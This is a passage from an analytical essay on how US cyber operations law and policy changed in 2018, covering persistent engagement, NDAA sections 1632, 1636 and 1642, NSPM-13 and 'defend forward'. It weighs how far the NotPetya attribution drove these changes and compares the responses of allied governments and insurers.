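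Michael Fischerkeller, a defense researcher, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, developed the theory behind this approach. They argued that American officials had wrongly based their cyber strategy on nuclear deterrence, which threatens terrible punishment and succeeds if nobody uses the weapons. States use their hacking tools every day. They steal designs, break into power companies and spread propaganda, and they keep each act small enough that a military response would look excessive. A threat to punish a major attack does little to stop these smaller acts, yet hundreds of thefts over ten years might change the balance of power between two countries, even if no single theft does.

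Fischerkeller and Harknett also thought the structure of computer networks favors whoever acts continuously. Every connected state is always within reach of every other, and the software they all depend on changes constantly, so openings keep appearing and closing. A defender who acts only after an attack lets the attacker choose the time and place. *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) quotes the conclusion that constant contact creates "a strategic necessity to operate continuously in cyberspace". In a military journal, Nakasone wrote that American forces "cannot operate episodically" and "must take this fight to the enemy".

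The National Security Archive notes that Cyber Command consulted Harknett on the new approach, so his published praise for the paper as "a significant evolution" was not independent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, were more cautious about the goal. Their doctrine held that "permanent global cyberspace superiority is not possible", as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others*. That can be used to argue for persistent engagement, because a side that cannot keep an advantage has to keep winning it back, but it also means that the effort has no natural end.

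The vision paper gave Cyber Command no new powers. PPD-20, Obama's 2012 directive, still required the command to submit disruptive operations for review by other departments and sometimes by the president. The command wanted to confront foreign hackers every day, but this process was designed for occasional operations. The National Security Archive interpreted the paper as an attempt to change national strategy so that the rest of the government would have to act.

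### Section 1632: secret operations without a presidential finding

The *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) became law on 13 August 2018. Section 1632 addressed the long dispute over covert action. Under the amended text in the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity". Such activities fall outside the definition of covert action, so the president does not have to sign a finding for them.

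Chesney explains that "clandestine" usually describes an operation that nobody is meant to notice. That meaning could have excluded the operations in dispute, which were deniable ones that the victim may well notice but the United States does not want to acknowledge. Congress therefore wrote its own definition, which covers operations that "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".

The definition has two further conditions. The president or the defense secretary must authorize the operation, and the operation must serve one of several purposes, such as carrying out an approved war plan or defending against attacks on the United States. The list of purposes also includes the phrase "or as directed by the President or the Secretary". Since one of them has to approve the operation anyway, Chesney suspects that the list excludes nothing. The remaining safeguard is that approval, which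 the law does not require in writing. He considers it weaker than a finding, because a defense secretary can approve an operation without involving the White House.

The same section affirms that military cyber operations may take place "short of hostilities" and in areas where there is no fighting. It does not authorize any particular operation. The lawmakers who negotiated the final bill added that point. In the *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* (2018), they wrote that they did not expect the Pentagon to conduct clandestine attacks "unnecessarily or routinely", but they urged it to pursue "more active engagement" with adversaries. Cyber Command's vision of continuous operations fits the call for more engagement much better than the expectation of restraint.

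The law weakened the position of officials who had been using the covert action argument to slow operations down. Chesney (2018), in *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA*, guessed that they worked at the State Department, the CIA or the Justice Department. The White House sided with the Pentagon. It said it "strongly supports" treating cyber operations as traditional military activities, The Washington Times (2018) reported, but it objected to other language in the bill that it thought intruded on the president's discretion.

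Congress's Intelligence Committees also no longer receive a finding for these operations. Instead, a 2017 law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation. The secretary must also brief them every quarter. Because the notice comes after the operation, the committees can object to it or restrict later ones, but they cannot stop it.

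The main federal law against hacking exempts investigations and intelligence work but does not mention the armed forces. In a 2020 speech, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued that the law still did not apply to Cyber Command, partly because Congress had later approved the command's activities in the new statutes and must have assumed they were legal. Lawfare's analysis of the speech found this argument persuasive.

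### Section 1636: a national policy of responding

Section 1636 makes it national policy to use every kind of American power, offensive cyber operations among them, to deter or answer serious cyberattacks by foreign powers. It applies to attacks intended to do any of the following:

- kill or injure Americans or the citizens of allies
- significantly disrupt American democratic society or government, including critical infrastructure
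- threaten the armed forces' command, movement or industrial suppliers
- have an effect comparable to an armed attack, or endanger a vital interest

The section also tells the government to make critical infrastructure harder to attack and to develop ways to penalize attackers. It says that the United States should demonstrate its capabilities to adversaries "when appropriate". This is awkward because the United States prefers to keep its capabilities secret, and an adversary who sees a tool in use can often work out how to block it.

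A statement of policy does not authorize an operation, but this one shows how impatient Congress had become. In December 2017 it had ordered the president to produce a national cyber policy, and it withheld 40% of one defense agency's funding for White House communications support until a report on the policy arrived. The administration sent a six-page memorandum introducing a 63-page report. The negotiators complained that the memorandum was too short and that the report avoided difficult choices by recommending more working groups.

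They then listed questions for the administration to answer. One was whether the United States should sometimes respond immediately instead of waiting for "full technical attribution". Another was whether attacks on private companies outside critical infrastructure, such as several of NotPetya's victims, demanded a response. A third concerned the sovereignty of countries whose computers happen to host an adversary's malware. The Senate's draft had included a policy on sovereignty in cyberspace, but the negotiators removed it. Congress therefore passed the law without deciding how sure the government had to be before responding, or what it owed to a country where the malware was hosted.

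### Section 1642: attribution as a condition for action

Section 1642 is the only one of the three that authorizes action against particular countries. It applies when Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the government or people of the United States. Cyber Command may then take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat, and deter" the attacks. The statute counts attempts to influence American elections as part of such a campaign, so the section can apply to propaganda as well as to attacks that damage computers.

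The negotiators were annoyed with the Trump administration and its predecessors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they accused the administration of "passivity" toward Russian information operations and warned that this would encourage more aggression. Congress could not force the president to respond, but it could remove any doubt that he was allowed to. Chesney compares the section to a very narrow authorization for the use of military force, limited to cyber operations.

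The National Command Authority, meaning the president and the defense secretary, must first find that a campaign of attacks is under way and that one of the four countries is responsible. PPD-20 required planners to try to identify the adversary so that policymakers could weigh the risks, but under section 1642 the attacker's identity determines whether the authority exists. Suppose hackers are using a server in Asia to disable American hospitals. The section lets Cyber Command attack the server if the hackers work for the GRU as part of a continuing Russian campaign, but not if they are independent criminals using the same malware and server.

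The statute sets no standard of proof for this finding, and it does not require the two officials to consult the State Department, get the CIA's agreement or publish anything. Britain's attribution of NotPetya, which was public and gave a level of confidence, was more open than section 1642 requires for military action.

The defense secretary also helps make the finding and then receives the authority to act on it. Much of the evidence would probably come from the NSA, whose director also leads Cyber Command. The finding could still be right, since the NSA may well know more about foreign hackers than any other agency. But the people most likely to favor an operation would supply and judge the evidence for it, and the statute requires no one outside the Pentagon except the president to check their work.

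One finding can support many operations because it concerns a whole campaign. The section has no expiry date. The authority presumably ends when the campaign does, but the same two officials decide whether the attacks are still "ongoing". The defense secretary has to notify the defense committees of operations, as section 1632 also requires, and report once a year to a wider group of committees on the four countries' activities. Chesney points out that none of these reports goes to the public, so outsiders will rarely know whether anyone has used the section.

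A president may not need section 1642. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, holds that a president needs approval from Congress only for "war", meaning long and substantial fighting that usually puts American troops in serious danger. People who attack a foreign network from a base in Maryland are in little danger. On this view, most cyber operations need no approval from Congress and do not trigger the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which sets a 60-day deadline for withdrawing forces from hostilities. Chesney thinks that leaving a large population without electricity for a long time might be an exception, but he is not sure. He also warns that the reasoning is becoming outdated, because technology lets the United States do increasing harm without exposing its troops.

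The finding is therefore a condition only for using the authority that Congress gave. Without the finding, operations can still go ahead on the president's constitutional power. Chesney regards the section as extra legal protection for the operations the government was most likely to want. He rejects a possible argument that Congress, by approving operations against four countries, implicitly opposed similar ones against everyone else, because nothing in the text or the negotiators' statement supports it. Such opposition would matter because, as Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a 1952 Supreme Court opinion, a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

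NotPetya fits section 1642 poorly. The section lists Russia, but the malware was aimed mainly at Ukraine, and the American companies it damaged were infected through their business connections. To apply the section, a lawyer would have had to present NotPetya as part of a wider Russian campaign against Americans. Russia's interference in American elections was a much easier case, and Congress wrote it into the text. NotPetya is also hard to fit under section 1636, which depends on what the attacker intended.

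Congress widened the authority in December 2022. The president may now authorize Cyber Command to respond to a campaign by any foreign power, such as Pakistan or Belarus, against the US government or critical infrastructure. The president alone makes the finding. The government still has to decide that a foreign power is behind the attacks.

### NSPM-13: what is known and what is reported

Section 1632 settled which legal category an operation belonged to but left the approval process to the president. Chesney wrote on 26 July 2018 that the Pentagon still had to consult other agencies before conducting operations that would have effects outside combat zones. Trump replaced PPD-20 with NSPM-13 in August.

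Ney confirmed the memorandum's central feature in his 2020 speech, saying that it lets the president delegate well-defined authorities to the defense secretary for military operations in cyberspace. The president can thus approve a type of operation in advance, and the secretary can approve individual operations of that type when an opportunity comes up.

A later statute gives a better idea of what such a delegation involves. Since December 2019, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (2021), the defense secretary has had to notify the Armed Services Committees within 15 days when the president delegates a cyber authority that he and the secretary would otherwise hold together. The secretary must also report any plan approved under that authority, including its permitted activities, military objectives and the countries where it applies. These requirements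 suggest that the secretary works from plans with defined targets and aims rather than a general permission to hack. This evidence is indirect because Congress wrote the requirements more than a year after Trump signed the memorandum.

The limits of the delegation are known only from press reports. *The Washington Post* reported in September 2018, citing unnamed people familiar with the policy, that the military could now act without a lengthy approval process if an operation did not amount to a use of force or cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. The government has not published the memorandum's wording, so it is unclear whether the memorandum contains these limits or the sources were summarizing something more complicated.

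PPD-20 required the president's approval for operations likely to cause loss of life, serious damage to property or serious economic impact. If the report is accurate, the new threshold has a counterpart to all three. But PPD-20 also required his approval when an operation was likely to provoke significant retaliation or seriously harm foreign policy, and neither criterion appears in the press account. Diplomats worry most about these consequences, which an operation can have without breaking anything valuable. For example, an ally that discovers American hackers in its networks may be furious even if they deleted only Russian malware.

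Outsiders also don't know how much say other departments kept. Chesney wrote in September 2018 that the change had a vertical dimension, how far down the chain of command the power to approve operations went, and a horizontal one, how much consultation with other agencies survived. He could not tell whether Nakasone was able to approve some operations himself. The public description of NSPM-13 fits both a system in which the defense secretary decides after hearing the State Department's objections and one in which the State Department finds out afterward.

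### The Pentagon's promise to "defend forward"

In September 2018 the Pentagon published a summary of its new cyber strategy, about six pages long, and kept the full version secret. The White House published a separate National Cyber Strategy the same week, with more about international law and norms. The sentence that attracted the most attention was in the Pentagon's summary. It promised to "defend forward" and to disrupt or stop hostile hacking where it starts, even when the hacking falls short of armed conflict.

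The summary did not define "defend forward", so Chesney inferred its meaning from the context. He reasoned that "forward" had to mean outside American networks. Because the strategy dealt separately with collecting intelligence and preparing for war, he concluded that defending forward meant disrupting or even destroying something in a foreign network. He thought the target would more often be a computer in a third country that the adversary was using than the adversary's own system. According to his later account, some critics called the phrase a euphemism for attacking, while supporters thought the policy was overdue.

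The strategy made the central idea of Cyber Command's vision paper the policy of the whole Defense Department. It committed the department to using the legal authority it had just received, but created no new authority. In March 2018, Cyber Command had to explain why it should be allowed to act against a hostile server, whereas by October an official who wanted to leave the server alone had to argue against the department's published strategy.

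The summary was less clear about whose networks the policy would protect. Chesney noticed that the Defense Department would defend forward against operations targeting itself, but would only "collaborate" on the security of its contractors and other infrastructure it depended on. He suspected that the contrast was accidental, because the next sentence mentioned preempting sufficiently serious attacks on critical infrastructure. A food company or a parcel service, like some of NotPetya's victims, could not be sure from the summary that Cyber Command would act on its behalf.

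### One operation under both sets of rules

Suppose GRU hackers are running malware in American hospitals from a server they rent in a commercial data center in a neutral country. Cyber Command has secretly gained access to the server and wants to wipe it without admitting that the United States was responsible. The hackers move to a new server every couple of weeks. The table shows how Cyber Command's request for approval would be handled under the rules in force at the start of 2018 and under those in force at the end of the year.

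| Step | Under PPD-20 | Under the 2018 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether it is covert action | Lawyers disagree; if it is, the president has to sign a finding | It is not, provided the president or the defense secretary authorizes it |
| Identifying the hackers | Planners make "all reasonable efforts" | The president and the defense secretary find that Russia is running a campaign, if they rely on section 1642 |
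| Consulting other departments | State, Justice, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies take part and can send objections upward | Not public |
| Getting the neutral country's consent | Required, with exceptions | Not public |
| Final approval | The president, if significant consequences are likely; otherwise the military after coordination | The defense secretary, if the president has delegated the authority; otherwise probably the president |
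| Telling Congress | Defense committees within 48 hours afterward; Intelligence Committees if it is covert action | Defense committees within 48 hours afterward |

Under PPD-20, the State Department or the CIA could take an objection to a higher committee, and the hackers might have moved before anyone decided. Under the 2018 rules, the president could have approved operations against GRU servers months earlier, and the defense secretary could then have approved this one in time to catch the hackers.

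The known rules leave open the questions most likely to cause trouble. Section 1642 allows action in "foreign cyberspace", not just in the four countries' own territory, so the server in the neutral country could be a target. But the statute does not settle whether wiping the server would violate that country's sovereignty, or whether the United States must ask its government first. NSPM-13 may have kept PPD-20's consent rule, weakened it or dropped it.

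It can also be hard to judge whether an operation would cross the reported threshold. Suppose the data center has put the Russian hackers' files on the same machine as a local clinic's records. Wiping the whole machine could endanger patients, so the operation might cross the threshold and have to go to the president. Deleting only the hackers' files would probably stay below it, but someone has to judge whether Cyber Command can tell those files from the clinic's records remotely. Under PPD-20, the head of the department that wanted the operation judged its consequences first, but other departments could challenge that judgment. The public record does not show who can challenge the Pentagon's judgment under NSPM-13.

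### Whether constant contact invites escalation

The main objection to persistent engagement is that the other side may misread it. Chesney describes three reasons for breaking into a foreign system that can look the same to whoever discovers the intruder: to spy, to prepare to disable the system in a future war, or to be found so that the owner feels threatened. An officer who finds American code in a Russian air defense network cannot be sure why it is there. If relations are already tense, he may advise his superiors to assume the worst. The more often Cyber Command enters foreign networks, the more often this will happen. Chesney reports that a Chinese scholar and former army colonel called the new posture destabilizing.

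Fischerkeller and Harknett expected the opposite. They argued that states already had a strong interest in keeping their hacking below the level that would start a war, and that each side would learn from regular contact what the other would tolerate. They called this tacit agreement "agreed competition". For example, if Cyber Command wipes a server and Russia replaces it without retaliating, both governments learn that such operations are acceptable. They thought American restraint was more dangerous, because it let adversaries keep trying bolder attacks until one provoked a crisis. The lawmakers who complained about "passivity" made a simpler version of the same argument.

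This is plausible for small operations with predictable effects. Wiping a hacking unit's server delays its work and gives its government little reason to risk a war. But tacit bargaining works only if each side can control what it does and recognize what the other side intended. Both were a problem with NotPetya. It spread far beyond Ukraine, even into Russia, and Western governments took months to say publicly who was responsible. A government interpreting such an event during a crisis may not conclude that it was an accident.

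Congress asked the administration for criteria showing when a cyber response would be "particularly escalatory", and when that risk would outweigh the drawbacks of doing nothing or of relying on sanctions, prosecutions and diplomacy. It made this request in the same document that explained the new authorities in sections 1632 and 1642, so it approved the operations before it had an answer. The law now also requires the Pentagon to consider the "spiral escalatory effects" of countries building more powerful offensive tools when it reviews its cyber forces every four years.

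The risk also depends heavily on the target. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy covered both disrupting hackers' activity and preparing capabilities for a crisis or war, which can mean gaining access in advance to systems that an adversary's military depends on. The theory of agreed competition is somewhat reassuring about wiping hackers' servers, but much less so about hidden access to an air defense network, because the network's owner has to judge what the intruder is planning before anything has happened.

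## How far the attribution caused the new rules

Most of the changes had begun before Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and some had begun before the attack. The people who argued publicly for new rules also talked far more about Russia's interference in the 2016 election than about NotPetya. The order of events does fit the idea that the accusation led to the new powers, because President Trump signed the defense act 179 days after the accusation, on 13 August 2018, and replaced PPD-20 the same month.

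The attack, the CIA's secret conclusion about it and the public accusation came months apart, and each could have influenced policy separately. Officials who read the CIA's report in November 2017 could act on it before the public accusation in February 2018. NotPetya could therefore have influenced a decision made that December without the public attribution playing any part.

### The order of events

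| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2016 | Obama signs the act that elevates Cyber Command | Before the attack |
| February 2017 | A Pentagon advisory board recommends threatening what hostile leaders value most | Before the attack |
| April 2017 | The head of Strategic Command tells senators that a plan for the elevation is ready | Before the attack |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | Attack |
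| 15 August 2017 | Trump orders the elevation | Between attack and attribution |
| November 2017 | The CIA concludes that the GRU was responsible | Between attack and attribution |
| 12 December 2017 | Congress demands a national cyber policy and withholds money until it gets a report | Between attack and attribution |
| 15 February 2018 | Britain and the United States blame the Russian military; Cyber Command circulates its one-page strategy | Attribution |
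| 27 February and 1 March 2018 | Senators question Rogers and Nakasone | After the attribution |
| 15 March 2018 | The Treasury announces sanctions | After the attribution |
| 23 March 2018 | Cyber Command releases its full vision paper | After the attribution |
| 4 May 2018 | Cyber Command becomes a full combatant command | After the attribution |
| 6 June 2018 | The Senate Armed Services Committee releases the text of its defense bill | After the attribution |
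| 1 August 2018 | The Senate passes the final bill | After the attribution |
| 13 August 2018 | Trump signs the act | After the attribution |
| August 2018 | Trump replaces PPD-20 with NSPM-13 | After the attribution |
| 18 and 20 September 2018 | The Pentagon and the White House publish their cyber strategies | After the attribution |

The attribution cannot have caused Cyber Command's elevation, because Congress had required the elevation six months before the attack. It almost certainly did not cause the vision paper either. Defense Daily's *New Cyber Command Strategy Emphasizes Offensive Operations* dates the full version's release to 23 March, five weeks after the attribution, but the one-page version was already circulating on the day of the attribution. Cyber Command must have settled on the main ideas earlier.

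People close to the command say those ideas came from its own experience. Richard Harknett, a political scientist who helped to develop persistent engagement, wrote for Lawfare that the vision paper drew on eight years of operations. *Ten Years In*, a collection on cyber strategy, describes the vision paper and the Pentagon's 2018 strategy as the outcome of a decade of "operational learning and doctrinal development". The dates support this account, although insiders have reason to present a new doctrine as the product of long experience.

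The doctrine was also a poor fit for NotPetya. Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller designed it for small, constant intrusions, whereas NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage in a few days. Someone starting from NotPetya might just as easily have concluded that the United States needed a more frightening threat of punishment, the approach Harknett and Fischerkeller rejected. They could reasonably reply that constant surveillance of the GRU's hackers might have revealed the attack in advance, but they had developed the doctrine for other reasons.

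It is less clear whether the attribution caused the defense act's cyber provisions, because Congress wrote them afterward. Some of them continued an older argument. Section 1636, which sets the policy of responding to serious attacks, requires the president to update a report that Congress had demanded in December 2017 (U.S. Congress, 2018). The dispute over whether cyber operations were traditional military activities went back to at least 2011. The authority to act against named countries was new, and the best evidence of why Congress created it is what senators and their staff wrote at the time.

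Less is known about the origins of NSPM-13 than about any of the other changes, because the discussions that led to it are secret. A change of personnel may explain its timing better than any cyberattack does. John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and abolished the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator within weeks. The memorandum came four months after his arrival.

### Who mentioned NotPetya, and for what purpose

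The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned the outgoing and incoming heads of Cyber Command, Admiral Rogers and General Nakasone, within two weeks of the attribution. The hearings were the obvious place for the senators, who were about to rewrite the law, to show any alarm about the accusation. But the 2016 election took up more than half of Rogers's hearing on 27 February, according to Senator James Inhofe, who complained about it at Nakasone's hearing two days later (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Nominations*, 2018). Inhofe, a Republican, thought his colleagues were trying to discredit the president and asked them not to do the same to Nakasone. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat, then told Nakasone that the Russians were conducting information operations "as we speak" and that "we have to do something".

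The Senate Armed Services Committee had also sent Nakasone a long list of written questions, published as *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Paul Nakasone, USA* (2018). One group was about using Cyber Command's teams to disrupt Russian influence operations, and another was about whether the Pentagon deferred too much to other departments. Neither the questions nor Nakasone's answers mention NotPetya. As an example of North Korean aggression, he cited the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures rather than WannaCry, which the White House had blamed on North Korea less than three months earlier.

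The senators came closest to discussing NotPetya when they asked about hacking tools stolen from the CIA and the NSA, which attackers were adapting for use against American and allied networks. NotPetya was the most expensive example. The senators asked whether the government had warned the public adequately, and whether officials should consider the risk to society as a whole when deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret, but they did not ask how to punish the attackers. Nakasone said he could not comment on the reported thefts and thought the existing process struck the right balance. The exchange shows that NotPetya could have supported a case for restricting the NSA as well as for giving more freedom to the military command that shared its leader.

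The committee explained its own cyber provisions in a report that accompanied the Senate's bill. That explanation, by the Senate Armed Services Committee, does not mention NotPetya, but it has a good deal about Russian propaganda. The Senate's version of what became section 1642 applied to Russia alone. It let the Pentagon watch Russian operators outside the United States who were doing any of four things:

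- stealing and releasing information from political campaigns
- planting misleading stories in American media
- building networks of hijacked computers and fake accounts to spread those stories
- preparing attacks on critical infrastructure that would cause casualties, serious damage or major disruption

Three of the four concern influence operations. The fourth could cover something like NotPetya, but only if the planners intended to attack American infrastructure. The committee said it had heard testimony, in open and closed hearings, on whether Cyber Command could identify and disrupt people running influence operations in the United States. It concluded that the threat was serious enough to justify "active countervailing actions" and that disrupting the operators would not be escalatory. The final act added China, North Korea and Iran.

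Reporters also connected the bill with election interference. *Senate bill could empower America to hack back* (Lynch, 2018) asked readers to imagine that Russia had hacked the midterm elections through computers in Ukraine. It used this hypothetical example even though NotPetya, a real Russian attack, had spread from Ukraine less than a year earlier. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar, told Lynch that the bill might have widened the idea of self-defense to include "significant disruptions of democratic society". When negotiators released the final text in July, the headline of Military.com's *Lawmakers* (2018) was about using cyberattacks against countries that meddle in American elections.

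The two strategies published in September refer to NotPetya only indirectly, if at all. In its summary, the Department of Defense (2018) accuses China of stealing sensitive information and Russia of using information operations to influence Americans and "our democratic processes". The summary names no individual attack, so the absence of NotPetya means little by itself. The absence of destructive malware from the description of Russia is more revealing, because the department could have mentioned it without naming an incident.

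NotPetya is easier to recognize in the White House's *National Cyber Strategy of the United States of America* (2018). It accuses Russia, Iran and North Korea of "reckless cyber attacks" that hurt American and international businesses, and the White House had called NotPetya "reckless" that February. It also warns that lost or delayed shipments could cause serious economic disruption, as happened when NotPetya disabled Maersk's computers. For shipping, it proposes clearer responsibilities, better international coordination and sturdier systems, none of which requires Cyber Command to attack anyone.

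Bolton made the clearest connection between NotPetya and offensive operations. On a 20 September call with reporters about the White House strategy, he cited NotPetya, WannaCry and a 2018 attack on the city of Atlanta as evidence that governments were under siege from states and criminals, according to Washington Technology's *White House touts new cyber strategy* (2018). He also confirmed that Trump had rescinded PPD-20, and said, "We're going to do a lot of things offensively". So a senior official used NotPetya to justify the new policy, but as one of three examples and after the president had approved it.

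Others drew the opposite lesson from the attack. Dave Weinstein, a former Cyber Command civilian, told C4ISRNet that American operations had to be limited in scope because the United States would not want to be responsible for another NotPetya. Unlike Bolton, he treated the attack as a warning about the damage an offensive operation can do once it spreads beyond its target.

This evidence is limited because officials may have discussed NotPetya at length in closed hearings and classified memoranda. Nakasone also declined to say in public whether his forces had orders to prepare against Russian influence operations. But NotPetya itself did not need to be kept secret after 15 February. Senators could quote the White House on it, and it would have been a strong argument because it had cost American companies money and disrupted American hospitals, but they had another example they cared about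 more.

### The rival causes

Election interference is the strongest rival explanation. Congress named it in section 1642, the Senate committee gave it as the reason for the original version, and it dominated at least one of the two hearings. It also explains the political pressure for the act better than NotPetya does. Rogers confirmed in February that Trump had not ordered any retaliation for the interference, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia and China ‘do not fear us,’ says Trump’s pick*. Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator, complained that officials kept telling the committee, "we get hit and we don't retaliate". Democrats, who blamed Trump's attitude to Russia, and some Republicans, who thought the government was too timid in general, could both vote for the same provision.

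The idea of answering the interference with cyber operations also predates NotPetya. In February 2017 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the United States develop the means to threaten what hostile leaders value most, and considered this a suitable response to Russia's campaign in the 2016 election. A year later the senators asked Nakasone whether it would help to show President Putin that the United States could threaten his sources of wealth and power, and he said yes.

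The attribution and the election interference are hard to separate completely, because both made Russia look more dangerous. Defense One (2018) reported that the Treasury's March sanctions punished Russia for both. The attribution on 15 February gave any senator already angry about the election another reason for anger, but that senator would still have been angry if Britain and the United States had said nothing about NotPetya. Without the 2016 interference, it is hard to see where the wording of section 1642 would have come from.

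The war against the Islamic State also contributed, by giving Cyber Command its first long experience of offensive operations against an active enemy. Nakasone led the task force that conducted them. Chesney notes that two older authorizations for the use of force, from 2001 and 2002, supplied the legal basis, so the command did not need a new statute for this work. The fighting showed what the command could do with permission, which made the rules elsewhere more frustrating. Even in this campaign, *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017, officials had disagreed over whether to warn other countries before Cyber Command deleted Islamic State material from servers on their territory. The campaign therefore helps explain why the military wanted faster approval, but not why Congress singled out Russia.

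Theft of American data was an older and more important grievance for the Pentagon. The defense strategy lists China's thefts before Russia's influence operations, and the White House strategy values the intellectual property China has stolen at trillions of dollars. Nakasone told senators that the amount of data leaving industry and government was as serious as espionage against American military technology. Because the thefts had been going on for many years, they explain the doctrine better than they explain the timing of the legal changes.

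Impatience with the approval process is the best explanation for NSPM-13. Senator Mike Rounds said at a hearing on 26 September 2018 that PPD-20 had "virtually paralyzed" Cyber Command's offensive operations outside armed conflict. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the command's deputy commander, told the same hearing that six months earlier the limits on its authority had caused him "much frustration". The Senate committee complained in its report that the legal argument over traditional military activities had limited the Pentagon's ability to conduct necessary operations, and that the executive branch had answered several years of requests for a cyber strategy with "insufficient" responses.

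Cyber Command's force was also nearly complete. Nakasone expected its last four teams to be ready by the end of June 2018, three months ahead of schedule. A command with a full force has more use for quick approvals than one with a few half-trained teams, and Cyber Command would have had its full force that summer with or without NotPetya.

These causes reinforced one another, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Impatience with PPD-20 was partly a reaction to attacks that the government had failed to answer, including NotPetya. Still, the cyber provisions did not need the extra support that a dramatic accusation might have brought. They were part of the annual defense bill, which usually passes easily because it also covers soldiers' pay and weapons. The final act passed the Senate by 87 votes to 10, as Reed noted in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization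 Bill* (2018).

### What other governments did after the same accusation

If blaming a foreign military tends to increase the power of a country's own military, the other countries that joined the accusation should show the same effect. Most of them did expand their cyber powers between 2017 and 2020. But several had started before the February 2018 attribution, and the new powers often went to intelligence agencies.

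Britain comes closest to the American pattern. In November 2020 the government announced a National Cyber Force to conduct offensive operations. The force is a partnership between the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so the military gained a share of a joint organization. It grew out of an offensive program the two had run together since 2014. The announcement came 33 months after the attribution, which is a long time for a reaction to a single event.

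Canada's dates are the hardest to reconcile with the theory that the attribution caused the new rules, because the government introduced the bill for the Communications Security Establishment Act on 20 June 2017, a week before NotPetya. The act, which took effect in August 2019, allows Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, to disrupt foreign computers. CSE is a civilian agency, although it answers to the defense minister, and the law requires the foreign minister to agree as well to any operation that is not purely defensive. During the same period, the United States was loosening the rules for its military.

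Australia's armed forces opened an Information Warfare Division on 1 July 2017, four days after the attack, so they must have planned it earlier. A year later, following a general review of intelligence, the country's signals intelligence agency became a separate statutory body within the defense portfolio. Both organizations gained, but neither change began with the accusation against Russia.

Denmark, the home of Maersk, had perhaps the best reason to react. On 28 January 2018, eighteen days before the public accusation, its parties agreed on a six-year defense plan with more money for cyber defense. Danish ministers may have known by then what their intelligence service thought about NotPetya, so the attack could have influenced the plan even though the accusation came too late to do so.

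The European Union's sanctions regime gave its member governments a new diplomatic and financial tool but did not expand any military's authority. It has the clearest link to NotPetya of all these measures, because the first sanctions were partly a response to that attack.

This comparison is a rough test because the countries are few, they share intelligence, and some may have followed the American example instead of reacting to the attack. It still suggests that a public attribution is not enough to give a military more power. Signals intelligence agencies that already had the skills and the legal mandate tended to receive the new powers. In the United States, the NSA's close ties to Cyber Command left the military well placed to benefit.

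### What American civilian agencies gained

Civilian agencies in the United States also gained authority in 2018. On 16 November Trump signed a law that renamed and strengthened an existing part of the Department of Homeland Security, creating the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA helps to protect civilian government networks and advises companies that run power grids, hospitals and other essential services. As with the military changes, the work had begun before the attribution. The House of Representatives had passed a version of the law in December 2017.

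The White House strategy promised Homeland Security more access to other civilian agencies' networks and the power to act directly to protect them, but excluded military and intelligence systems. It also included plans for a Cyber Deterrence Initiative, in which friendly governments would share intelligence, support one another's attributions and punish attackers together. The joint accusation of February 2018 looks very much like the model for this initiative. The State Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies handle most of this work, so the attribution's most direct institutional legacy was probably diplomatic.

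The civilian agency, CISA, mostly offers advice and help that private companies can refuse, while the military's Cyber Command received permission to disrupt computers in other countries. NotPetya was a better argument for CISA's work than for Cyber Command's, because better protection would have limited the damage no matter who was behind the attack, while disrupting attackers depends on finding them in time.

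### The insurers' war exclusion

The attribution also gave insurance companies an argument for refusing to pay. Many property policies exclude damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. In June 2018, less than four months after the White House blamed the Russian military, Zurich American Insurance cited such an exclusion when it refused a claim by Mondelēz, the food company. Mondelēz, which put its losses at more than $100 million, sued in Illinois that October. They settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms, without a court ruling on the exclusion.

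Merck's case led to court rulings. The drug maker claimed about $1.4 billion, roughly twice the figure Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp give for its losses, and its insurers relied on a similar exclusion. A New Jersey trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, noting that insurers had known for years that states conducted cyberattacks but had not changed their standard wording to exclude such attacks. On 1 May 2023 a state appeals court agreed. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on an accounting program used by ordinary businesses did not qualify, whether or not a government was behind it. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before New Jersey's highest court could hear the case.

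The appeals court's ruling made the attribution almost irrelevant. The insurers would have lost even if they had proved that GRU officers wrote the malware, because a member of a military can do something that is not military action under an insurance policy. The court's reasoning depends on the wording of one contract and the rule that courts read exclusions narrowly. It does not settle whether NotPetya was an act of war under international law.

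Insurers responded by changing the wording of their policies. In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members that new cyber policies would have to exclude some state-backed attacks and explain how the parties would decide which state was responsible. An official attribution may therefore matter more in a future lawsuit than it did in Merck's. Institutions that want to use an attribution sometimes have to change their own rules first, as Congress did with section 1642.

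### Whether the public wanted retaliation

An accusation can also lead to new rules through public opinion, if angry voters push their representatives to give the military more freedom. There is little sign that this happened after NotPetya. The Americans who suffered most were companies and their customers, and news coverage faded faster than coverage of the 2016 election.

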